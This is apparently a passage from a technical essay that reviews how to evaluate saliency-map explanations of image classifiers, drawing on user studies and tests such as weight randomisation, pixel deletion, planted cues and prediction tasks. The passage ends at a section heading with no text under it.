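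On CIFAR-10, the network with smoothing mislabelled 19.2% of the images, up from 9.1% without smoothing, yet the students trusted it more. They could not have taken the errors into account because they did not know which network they were rating. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, their increased trust was unwarranted if the contract is to label ordinary photographs correctly. If the contract is to withstand images altered by an attacker, the network with smoothing is much better, at 53.9% against 4.8%. But the students had no way of knowing that either, so it was luck that they put more trust in the better network.

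The 2020 definition does not determine which of these networks is more trustworthy, and the joint share could favor the less accurate one. Suppose users would approve 30% of the ordinary network's CIFAR-10 maps and 60% of those from the network with smoothing, regardless of whether the label is right. The joint share would be 0.909 × 0.3, or 27%, for the ordinary network and 0.808 × 0.6, or 48%, for the network with smoothing, even though the latter makes about twice as many mistakes.

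Accuracy should come first when it and the map judgements point to different networks. People act on the label, and an attractive map doesn't make a wrong label less harmful. The map is useful mainly as evidence about the network, and a user's approval shows only that the map is plausible. A workable rule is to fix in advance how much accuracy a network may lose against the baseline, say two points, and to compare the joint shares only of networks within this limit. If two have similar joint shares, the one with fewer approved maps among its errors is preferable. The network with smoothing lost about ten points, so it exceeds the limit. The second network of Gao and colleagues gained 0.8 points, though a sample of 750 images leaves some uncertainty about whether its true accuracy is within the limit.

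A limit of two points requires far more images than the 2020 study used. If two networks disagree about the label of one image in ten, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 6 points with 100 images and about 2 points with roughly 1,000. Because a program can check the labels without judges, the evaluator should calculate accuracy on the whole test set and keep the small random sample for the maps.

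The one good reason to accept a larger loss of accuracy is that the test set favours networks that rely on a spurious cue. If every boat in the test set is on water, a network that has stopped using the water may get fewer of these images right than one that still relies on it, so the loss may be a sign of progress. Anyone who argues this should be able to support it with a second test set that includes boats on trailers and lakes without boats. If the new network isn't more accurate on that set, the loss on the first set counts against it.

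## Checking that an approved map reflects what the network uses

A spurious cue is a feature that often appears with a label in the training data but is not part of the object, such as the water around a boat. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a classifier that relied on one. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from one of Google's image networks. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture had snow or a light background, whatever the animal looked like.

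The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After the students saw maps of the regions behind each prediction, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without maps, so the second look may explain part of the change, but probably not all.

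These useful maps would fail under the 2020 definition. Users who have to say whether a map highlights the wolf would call a map of the snow inaccurate, and this would count against the network even though the map exposes its fault. If another saliency method marked the wolf, which the classifier ignores, users would approve a map that hides the fault, and their approval would count in the network's favour.

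### Eight cases instead of four

Each of the four cases splits in two if the evaluator also considers whether the map is faithful, meaning it marks what the network used. The table shows invented examples for networks that tell wolves from huskies.

| Case | Photograph and label | The network used | The map marks | Does the 2020 definition lead to the right conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, faithful | Wolf, "wolf" | The head | The head | Yes, the network passes |
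| 1, unfaithful | Wolf in snow, "wolf" | The snow | The wolf | No, a faulty network passes |
| 2, faithful | Husky, "wolf" | The head | The head | Yes, the network confuses the animals |
| 2, unfaithful | Husky in snow, "wolf" | The snow | The husky | No, the network only seems to confuse the animals |
| 3, faithful | Wolf in snow, "wolf" | The snow | The snow | Yes, the network fails |
| 3, unfaithful | Wolf in snow, "wolf" | The head | The snow | No, a sound network fails |
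| 4, faithful | Husky in snow, "wolf" | The snow | The snow | Yes, the background caused the error |
| 4, unfaithful | Husky in snow, "wolf" | The head | The snow | No, the background only seems to have caused the error |

The definition misjudges all four unfaithful cases. When the label is right, an unfaithful map distorts the joint share, either by hiding the network's reliance on snow or by showing a reliance it doesn't have. When the label is wrong, the image stays outside the joint share, but the map leads the engineer to try to fix the wrong fault. The engineer might collect more photographs of huskies' faces, for example, when the network needs photographs of wolves without snow.

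In Case 3 with a faithful map, the network rightly fails the definition, but the map also counts as inaccurate. An engineer who takes this literally could switch to a saliency method that always marks the animal. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, 50 because of the animal and 30 because of the snow. The joint share is 50% with a faithful method but 80% with one that outlines the animal in every photograph, even though the network is the same and the maps no longer carry any information about it.

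The table is a simplification. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and an unfaithful map sometimes leads to the right verdict by luck, for instance if the network uses the wolf's ears and the map marks its tail. Users can also approve a faithful map and miss a problem, as with the network that told doctors from nurses by their faces. The evaluator therefore needs a sensible standard of visual accuracy as well.

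### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold what it learned in training, so a map that explains the network should change when those weights are destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test. The evaluator computes a map, replaces the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers, and computes the map again. The evaluator then repeats this for each earlier layer in turn, until the whole network is random. If the map still looks much the same, it did not depend on anything the network had learned.

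A companion test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn what a wolf looks like. Its maps should differ from those of the properly trained network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists three ways to compare the maps: SSIM, the correlation between summaries of their edges, and Spearman's rank correlation. The last of these compares the order in which two maps rank the regions of the image:

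$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of regions and $d$ is the difference between a region's two ranks. The table gives invented values for two saliency methods that produced the same map before randomisation.

| Region | Map before | Method A after | Method B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Body | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Tail | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Snow | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
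| Sky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With method A, only the tail and the snow swap ranks. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. With method B, the squared differences add up to 26, and the correlation is −0.3. Method A fails the test because its map still marks the wolf's head when the network no longer contains any information about wolves.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed in the 2018 study, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the two failing methods "essentially edge detectors". An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply, so it can outline a bird without using any network. Guided Grad-CAM has this problem because Guided Backpropagation is one of its components.

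This matters for the 2020 results because Halliwell and Lecue found the clearest user preference with Guided Grad-CAM. The maps must have depended partly on the weights, or users could not have preferred one network's maps so consistently. But the crisp outlines that make such a map look convincing may come more from the photograph than from the network.

The test can wrongly fail a map when the image contains a single prominent object. In a photograph of one bird against a plain sky, the bird has most of the edges, so even a random network responds to it. A map that correctly marks the bird for the trained network can therefore resemble the random network's map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the results depend on the images and the task. They built images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name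 the shape and another to name the digit. The maps marked whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version, so Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that, in general, a failure does not prove that a method is insensitive to the weights, because it may only show that the network's architecture produces pictures that look like explanations for that kind of task. This weakens the case against Guided Grad-CAM but does not refute it, since most test photographs are closer to the single bird than to the two-object images. An evaluator should run both versions on the network under test.

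Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence that a map reflects what the network uses. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier designed to explain its own predictions, reports low correlations between maps made before and after randomising the weights, and interprets them as a sign that the marked regions are what the model really sees. The low correlations show only that the maps depend on the weights. A method that always shifted the evidence from the snow to the wolf could also pass, as long as its maps changed when the weights did.

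### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion tests whether the regions on a map matter to the network's output. A program replaces pixels with some colour a few at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and records the network's probability for its label after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so a faithful map makes the probability rise quickly.

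A common score for deletion is the area over the perturbation curve, which is roughly the average fall in probability. For one image and $L$ steps it is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

where $f(x^{(0)})$ is the probability for the whole photograph and $f(x^{(k)})$ the probability after $k$ steps. The next table applies it to a network that recognises wolves by snow, again with invented numbers.

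| Share of the image removed | Probability of "wolf", following a map of the wolf | Probability of "wolf", following a map of the snow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.10 |

For the map of the wolf, the falls are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. They add up to 0.37, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.07. For the map of the snow, the falls add up to 2.35, which gives a score of 0.47. Deletion therefore gives the higher score to the map that users would reject, which is the correct result for this network.

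Filling the removed regions can distort the score. A photograph with grey holes is unlike the training images, so the network's output may change because of the holes rather than the missing evidence. The score also depends on the fill colour. White barely changes a patch of snow, so a map that correctly highlights the snow gets a poor score, but the same map might get an excellent score if the program fills the holes with dark green.

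### How far the tests agree with each other

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined how much such details affect the results. They trained a network that reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and ran their tests on all 10,000 test images. They compared plain gradients with three other saliency methods: gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value; deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the score back through the layers; and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution. They also included an edge detector that did not use the network.

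When they deleted the highest-scored pixels first, gradient × input did best with the gaps filled in the dataset's average colour, and SHAP did best with random colours. They also deleted the lowest-scored pixels first, which should barely change the probability if the map is faithful. On this test, deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which uses no information about the network, did best, while SHAP came third and gradient × input last.

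Tomsett and colleagues give a plausible explanation. An edge detector assigns low scores to large, even areas such as sky, and painting these in the average colour removes little information. SHAP and gradient × input also give negative scores to pixels that seem to count against the label, and the program deleted these first. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its confidence could not rise much. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods did better than random deletion.

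The rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this on a scale where 1 means the ranking is the same for every image and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, partly because the edge detector regularly ranked low, and it was 0.37 with the edge detector excluded. Scores also varied with the type of object. Maps of frogs scored better than average when the program deleted the highest-scored pixels first and worse when it deleted the lowest-scored ones first.

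Another test, called faithfulness, changes one pixel at a time and correlates the effects with the map's values. All the methods scored close to zero on average. Images that did well on this test did not reliably do well on ordinary deletion, which suggests that the two tests measure different properties. The correlation between their results ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for plain gradients. Even when ordinary deletion removed the same pixels in the same order, the results with average colours and with random colours correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

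Tomsett and colleagues stress that one network and one dataset can show only that such tests *can* be unreliable, and they did not test Grad-CAM. Their distinction between judging a saliency method and judging a single map still matters for the eight cases, because sorting images into these cases requires judging each map, and the tests were least consistent for single maps. An evaluator can more safely report a deletion score for the saliency method as a whole, with the spread across images, than claim that a particular map is faithful.

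*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) found a similar conflict between deletion and insertion. It tested six saliency methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing or restoring up to 45% of the pixels. For an ordinarily trained network, Grad-CAM came last on deletion, where it did worse than random noise, but it was the only method to beat random noise on insertion. The two tests do conflict here, but the study computed Grad-CAM at the network's first convolutional layer, although people normally use the last, so the result is weak evidence of how faithful ordinary Grad-CAM maps are.

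Nielsen and colleagues propose an alternative that leaves no holes in the image. Their program multiplies the map by a small number, adds it to the photograph, repeats this several times, and measures how much the network's accuracy falls. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, were the only methods that consistently beat random noise. But a plain gradient map measures how tiny changes to the pixels affect the score, so a test based on small changes favours it. Removing the snow altogether might matter a great deal, and this test could miss that.

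Nielsen and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with networks built to withstand noise. Earlier work had found that such networks tend to have more plausible maps, but they found no general gain in faithfulness. This is a reason for caution about a result from Bhusal and colleagues, whose student participants put more trust in the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks. The comparison is indirect because Nielsen and colleagues used other training methods, but better-looking maps are not enough to show that the maps are more faithful.

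### Retraining or filling the gaps more carefully

One way to deal with the unfamiliar holes is to train a network on images that contain them. ROAR ("remove and retrain") involves computing a map for every training image, replacing the highest-scored pixels, and training a new network with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images. If the saliency method found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. Tomsett and colleagues point out that ROAR takes a lot of computing and scores only the saliency method, not individual maps.

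Nielsen and colleagues object, more basically, that retraining changes the network under examination. Suppose the maps for the network that recognises wolves by snow faithfully mark the snow. After ROAR removes the snow from every training image, the new network may learn to recognise wolves by their heads and reach the same accuracy. That result would suggest that the maps had missed the important pixels. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels are enough to learn the task, and they often are when an image has several useful cues.

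The alternative is to keep the network and replace the removed pixels with realistic ones, such as grass instead of snow. This reduces the risk that the network responds to the hole, but the new pixels can also be evidence for a class. A program that fills gaps to match their surroundings will probably replace a patch of snow with more snow. The probability of "wolf" then stays high, and the map seems wrong even though it is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance which replacement will keep an image within the range of what the network has learned.

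Evaluators who use deletion should therefore repeat it with at least two ways of filling the deleted pixels, and compare the saliency method with random deletion and an edge detector. If the saliency method beats both under each filling, its maps contain some information about the network. If the best method changes with the filling, the result is inconclusive. A more direct way to check whether the network relies on snow is to swap the backgrounds of 50 wolf and husky photographs and count how many predicted labels change, which doesn't require a map.

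### Planting a known cue

An evaluator can get closer to ground truth by building a spurious cue into the training data. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, did this with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had a one-word caption at the bottom. They trained four networks with different amounts of noise in the captions. At 0% noise, a photograph of a cab always had the caption "cab". At 30%, each photograph had a 30% chance of having a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the right one.

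To find out what each network relied on, Kim and colleagues tested it on photographs without captions. The more its accuracy fell, the more it had depended on the caption rather than the picture. All four networks relied more on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers the balance depended on the noise.

Fifty people recruited online then used saliency maps to judge how important the picture and the caption were to a network. The experiment used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two saliency methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Each person completed six tasks for one network, one for each combination of the three classes and two methods. In each task, they saw four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

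The maps showed people whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%). For cabs at 0% noise, people rated the caption as more important, although the network relied on the picture. In more than half of the conditions, people either rated the two about equally or favoured the wrong one. Whenever one saliency method led people to the right answer, the other did not. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so an evaluator could not have filtered out the mistakes by keeping only confident answers.

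Fifty people each did six tasks, giving 300 answers. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so the result does not rule out a small benefit. The standard for a right answer was also approximate, because high accuracy on photographs without captions shows that a network can use the picture, but it might still use both when a caption is present. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps might have separated a picture from a caption more clearly.

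The students in the wolf experiment did much better, with 25 out of 27 naming the snow. They had more training than the online workers, and their classifier depended almost entirely on one large region. They also saw maps from LIME, a method that varies the input and fits a simple model to the changes in output. The two results are compatible, because maps can help trained readers spot a blatant spurious cue and still fail to show less trained readers how much a network relies on each of two cues. An evaluator can't assume that their own case is as easy as the wolf experiment.

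Kim and colleagues propose replacing maps with their own method. To test whether snow matters, an evaluator collects photographs of snow and random photographs, and trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal activations for the two sets. This gives a direction in the activations, called a concept activation vector, that represents snow. The evaluator then calculates, for each photograph of a wolf, whether a small step in this direction would raise the "wolf" score. If it would for 90 out of 100 photographs, the concept's score is 0.9.

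A random collection of photographs also produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ consistently from 0.5. In the caption experiment, the concept scores closely followed the networks' approximate reliance. But the researchers did not ask people to interpret these scores, so there is no equivalent result to compare directly with the 52%. The evaluator also has to think of snow before testing for it, whereas a faithful map can reveal a cue nobody suspected.

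A planted cue can also show whether the map for an individual image is faithful, which deletion cannot. Suppose an evaluator pastes a small red sticker onto 90% of the training photographs of boats, trains a copy of the network, and compares the copy's label for each test photograph with and without the sticker. If adding the sticker changes the label from "car" to "boat", the sticker was decisive, and a faithful map for "boat" has to mark it.

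Suppose the sticker changes the label of 80 photographs, and the map marks the sticker in 52 and the car in the other 28. Judges who see only the maps and don't know about the sticker would approve those 28, so 35% of the maps would pass even though the copy relied on the sticker. An evaluator who finds such a rate should not treat the original network's joint share as evidence of sound reasoning. A low rate is more encouraging but leaves some doubt, because the copy is a different network and a sharp-edged sticker is easier to mark than a diffuse cue such as snow or a hairstyle.

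### Where people look and what the network uses

If people and networks used the same features, a map that matched human attention would probably also be faithful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tested this with eye-tracking data for 144 ImageNet photographs in 18 classes. Participants named the object as quickly as they could in one task, and typed an explanation of why the photograph belonged to its class in another. The researchers then blurred the points where participants' eyes rested to make a human attention map for each photograph and task.

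Liu and colleagues treated the human attention maps as if they were saliency maps for two networks, ResNet-50 and Xception, and scored their faithfulness with deletion and insertion. Neither group of participants knew anything about the networks, and the attention maps from both tasks were less faithful than the maps from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. The attention maps from the explanation task scored higher for faithfulness than those from the naming task, perhaps because people look at more of the relevant features when they have to justify an answer.

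They then adjusted the saliency maps to resemble human attention more closely, without changing the networks. The adjusted maps were more plausible, correlating above 0.7 with the attention maps from the explanation task. They were also slightly less faithful in most comparisons, though Xception's insertion score improved. Users in a study like the one in 2020 would probably find the new maps more accurate, so the change would look like progress.

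The results were the opposite for object detection, where a network has to find every object of certain kinds in an image. Participants searched driving scenes for vehicles, and their attention maps were usually more faithful than the saliency maps. Adjusting the saliency maps towards human attention improved plausibility and, with one exception, faithfulness. This may be partly because the existing saliency methods were poor for this task, since some of their maps had grid patterns caused by the network's design. People and detection networks may also use similar features to detect vehicles.

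Even there, a map's plausibility was a poor guide to its faithfulness. The correlation between a map's similarity to human attention and its insertion score was 0.09 for one detection network and 0.18 for the other, so similarity accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in insertion scores. With deletion, the correlations were slightly negative and not statistically significant. These figures depend on the tests that Tomsett and colleagues found unreliable, so noise could be hiding a stronger link. But the results don't support using a user's approval of a classification map as a substitute for a faithfulness test.

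### Whether plausibility still matters

People can make maps look acceptable without changing the network's reasoning, so approval is the weakest evidence of that reasoning when someone has selected or adjusted the maps to win it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to pursuing plausibility at all. They argue that users want to understand how a program reached a decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was right. A persuasive explanation does the most harm when the decision is wrong. They therefore consider pursuing plausibility an ethical issue as well as a technical one.

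Their example is a program that classifies film reviews in two steps: one component selects words, and another classifies the review using only those words. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The first component has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it has in effect already classified the review as negative. It has also learned from human examples to select acceptable words, so it sends "disappointed" to the second component. Readers see a sensible reason for the classification and can't tell that "Iran" determined it.

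One reply is that an explanation is useless if readers can't understand it. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't help readers understand the network. Liu and colleagues pursue plausibility partly to make explanations more accessible to users. Jacovi and Goldberg partly accept this reply. They also hold that faithfulness is not enough, because readers must interpret the explanation in the way it actually works.

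They tested this with three programs of the two-step kind. Another classifier received only the positions of the selected words and tried to recover the program's answer. On news stories in four classes, it succeeded between 35% and 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. The positions therefore carried information about the answer that readers would not think to look for. Readers who assume that only the meaning of the words matters could be mistaken, although this does not prove that the programs used the information in the positions. Readers can make a similar mistake with saliency maps. If a map highlights a wolf's back, they may think the network recognised the fur, but it may have responded to the snow lying there.

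The reply is right about legibility, which is whether readers can tell what a map marks and which question it answers. A blurred map with a clear colour scale can be worth a small loss of faithfulness if the evaluator measures the loss. But a map can be legible without marking the object. The maps in the wolf experiment were legible, and they were useful because they marked an implausible reason for the answer "wolf". Selecting for plausible maps would have removed the evidence that helped reduce the number of students who trusted the classifier from ten to three.

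Judges can report what the marked area covers, which tests whether the map is legible. They can also say whether what it covers would be a good reason for the label, which is a judgement about the network. That judgement is informative only to the extent that the map is faithful, so the evaluator should test the saliency method before asking for it. If the method does badly, the evaluator should report the prediction accuracy and leave out the joint share. If it does well and the judges still reject many maps, the evaluator should look for a spurious cue in the training data before trying to improve the maps.

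## Testing whether approved maps help people judge the network

Even a faithful, well-placed map may not help users decide when to rely on the network. In their 2020 experiment, Halliwell and Lecue inferred greater trust from users' preferences, but no user had to decide whether to accept a label.

To test the inference, an evaluator has to let users accept or reject the network's labels, then measure the share of correct labels they accept, $r$, and the share of wrong labels they accept, $w$. Trust is calibrated if people rely on a system as much as it deserves, which for single labels means a high $r$ and a low $w$. Someone who accepts 80% of the labels from a network with 80% accuracy has about the right amount of trust overall, but if they pick those labels at random, they accept wrong labels at the same rate as correct ones. The acceptance gap, $r - w$, measures how well people distinguish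 correct labels from wrong ones.

### When trust rises for right and wrong labels alike

Suppose users without maps accept 60% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. With maps, they accept 80% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. They trust the network more, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so the maps have not helped them tell right labels from wrong ones.

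A study that reports only how often users decide correctly can miss this. A correct decision means accepting a right label or rejecting a wrong one, so for a network with accuracy $a$ the share of correct decisions is

$$D = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

The table applies this to three sets of 100 labels.

| Right labels in the set | Correct decisions without maps | Correct decisions with maps |
|---|---|---|
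| 80 | 48 + 12 = 60 | 64 + 8 = 72 |
| 50 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| 20 | 12 + 48 = 60 | 16 + 32 = 48 |

If both shares rise by $t$, $D$ changes by $(2a-1)t$. The same maps therefore seem helpful when the network is mostly right and harmful when it is mostly wrong. A user who accepted every label in the first set without looking would do better still, with 80 correct decisions.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, measured how often people believe right and wrong predictions. (This is a different Kim from the one who led the caption experiment.) They recruited 50 people online for each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of the network's prediction and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge.

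With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, a gap of only 5 points. With maps of ImageNet photographs, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. For three kinds of network designed to produce explanations with their predictions, the gaps on the birds ranged from 3 to 20 points.

Kim and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The small gaps show that people found it hard to spot errors. But every participant saw an explanation, because without one or a class name they would have had nothing to judge. The study therefore can't show how much of the trust came from the maps. People may believe about two thirds of a computer program's predictions even without an explanation.

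Participants still valued the explanations enough that they would choose a network without them only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their results.

### Ratings, performance and metrics in one experiment

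In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured trust, ability and the mathematical quality of the maps in one study. The 166 participants (168 in the methods section) were graduates in information or communication technology, and about half had no experience with saliency maps. Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME.

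Participants judged a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on images from twelve random ImageNet classes. For each class, they studied three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of the class the network labelled correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

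| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the network | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Trustworthiness of the network | 3.74 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

None of the differences in trust or satisfaction was statistically significant. Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy better than the other two groups, by 2.2 points over Guided Backpropagation users (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.2) and 3.2 points over LIME users (1.3 to 5.1). They also made fewer wrong predictions than LIME users, but not significantly fewer than Guided Backpropagation users. These effects were small. Over all 72 photographs, Grad-CAM users averaged about 27 wrong predictions and LIME users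 about 29.

Kares and colleagues describe these error rates as slightly better than chance, by which they mean 50%. But if the network labelled three quarters of the photographs correctly, which would be typical for a ResNet-50, all three groups did worse than they would have by answering "right" every time, which would have given an error rate of 25%.

The ratings didn't show which maps were more useful, so an evaluator who had asked only about trust would have judged the methods equal. However, unlike the 2020 experiment, which compared networks, this one compared methods on a single network. It also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any method increased trust or ability. The display may have favoured Grad-CAM, whose maps lay over a clearly visible photograph. The photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps, although all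 groups saw the original above each map.

Kares and colleagues expected Guided Backpropagation to do best with users, but it instead did best on the mathematical metrics, leading on four of the seven. Two of the seven, insertion and deletion, are described in the previous section. Monotonicity measures whether a pixel's value on the map matches its effect on the network's output. Sparseness and entropy measure how concentrated a map is, and average sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the photograph changes slightly. The energy pointing game measures the share of the map's values that lies inside a box around the object.

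The last two columns show whether classes with better-scoring maps also had better accuracy estimates, as the researchers expected, or worse ones. They list only statistically significant results.

| Metric | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop. | LIME | Better estimates | Worse estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | High | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | | LIME |
| Deletion | Low | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 | Guided Backprop., LIME | |
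| Monotonicity | High | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 | | Guided Backprop. |
| Sparseness | Low | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 | | Guided Backprop., LIME |
| Entropy | Low | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 | Guided Backprop. | Grad-CAM |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 | | Grad-CAM, LIME |
| Energy pointing game | High | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 | Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop. | |

Five of the twelve significant associations went in the expected direction. For Grad-CAM, estimates were about 1.4 points closer to the truth when an extra 10% of the map was inside the box. Kares and colleagues call the other seven associations counterintuitive. For example, Grad-CAM and LIME users made better estimates for classes with less stable maps. The researchers suggest that sensitive maps may help people assess how a map responds to small changes, but participants never saw maps of slightly altered photographs.

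Some of these results have simpler explanations. Grad-CAM maps are broad and blurry, while Guided Backpropagation leaves most pixels near zero, so it is odd that Grad-CAM scores best for sparseness. If a high score actually means a more concentrated map, two of the seven counterintuitive associations are what we would expect.

Each association also rests on only twelve sets of maps, because everyone in a group saw the same classes. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. If the classes with unstable maps happened to have accuracies that were easy to guess, instability would seem to help. The same doubt applies to the expected associations. The evidence is stronger that, overall, the method with the best metrics did not produce the best estimates.

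### Predicting what the network will do

Earlier experiments did include groups that saw no maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a VGG-16 would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples: six where the network had found the animal, three where it had missed it, and three where it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the test photograph.

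Participants who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, and those who didn't were right 55.1% of the time (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. Seeing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference. Participants overestimated how often the network would be right. They expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs.

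The paper's figures suggest that the maps helped participants mainly on photographs the network got wrong. Across all participants, the success rate was 79.4% on photographs the network got right, 46.9% on false alarms and 36.7% on missed animals. Participants who saw maps scored 49.2% on false alarms and 43.8% on missed animals. If the groups with and without maps were equal in size, those without maps scored about 45% on false alarms and 30% on missed animals, and both groups scored about 79% on photographs the network got right.

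Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from anticipating mistakes, which is what calibrated trust requires. But even with maps, people predicted the mistakes slightly less accurately than chance. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design was not suited to comparing kinds of outcome.

People who saw the maps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often than people who didn't, and colour and background less often. This shift could mislead them if the network relies on contrast or lighting, which a map can't assign to particular pixels.

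*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measures how well a method's maps help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice. Some saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, because a map could reveal the answer without improving understanding. A method's usefulness is the accuracy of people who studied with its maps divided by the accuracy of people who studied without maps.

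The researchers recruited 1,150 people for three tasks. In one, a network told wolves from huskies by their backgrounds, as in the original snow experiment. In another, a network told two plant families apart by their leaves. In the third and hardest, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half the photographs in the wolf and fox tasks had wrong labels, so people could not do well just by naming the animal.

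Grad-CAM raised accuracy on wolves and huskies from 61.6% to 82.5%, a usefulness of 1.34. For leaves, plain gradients and two related methods helped significantly, while Grad-CAM's usefulness of 1.10 was not statistically significant. No method helped with the foxes, where Grad-CAM's usefulness was 0.90. A control group saw maps that marked visually striking parts of the image without using the network. These maps did not help with wolves and huskies (0.95), so Grad-CAM's benefit there did not come merely from giving people something extra to look at.

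Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the network used, but not which feature of that part. If one class has snow behind the animal and the other has grass, knowing the location is enough to tell what the network used. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the network responded to their shape, size or colour. The marked regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task, which supports this explanation. But the study had only three tasks, and they also differed in other ways, so the explanation is still a plausible hypothesis. Faithfulness, as measured by deletion, did not explain the results. If anything, methods with higher faithfulness scores were less useful.

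### Deciding whether a label is right

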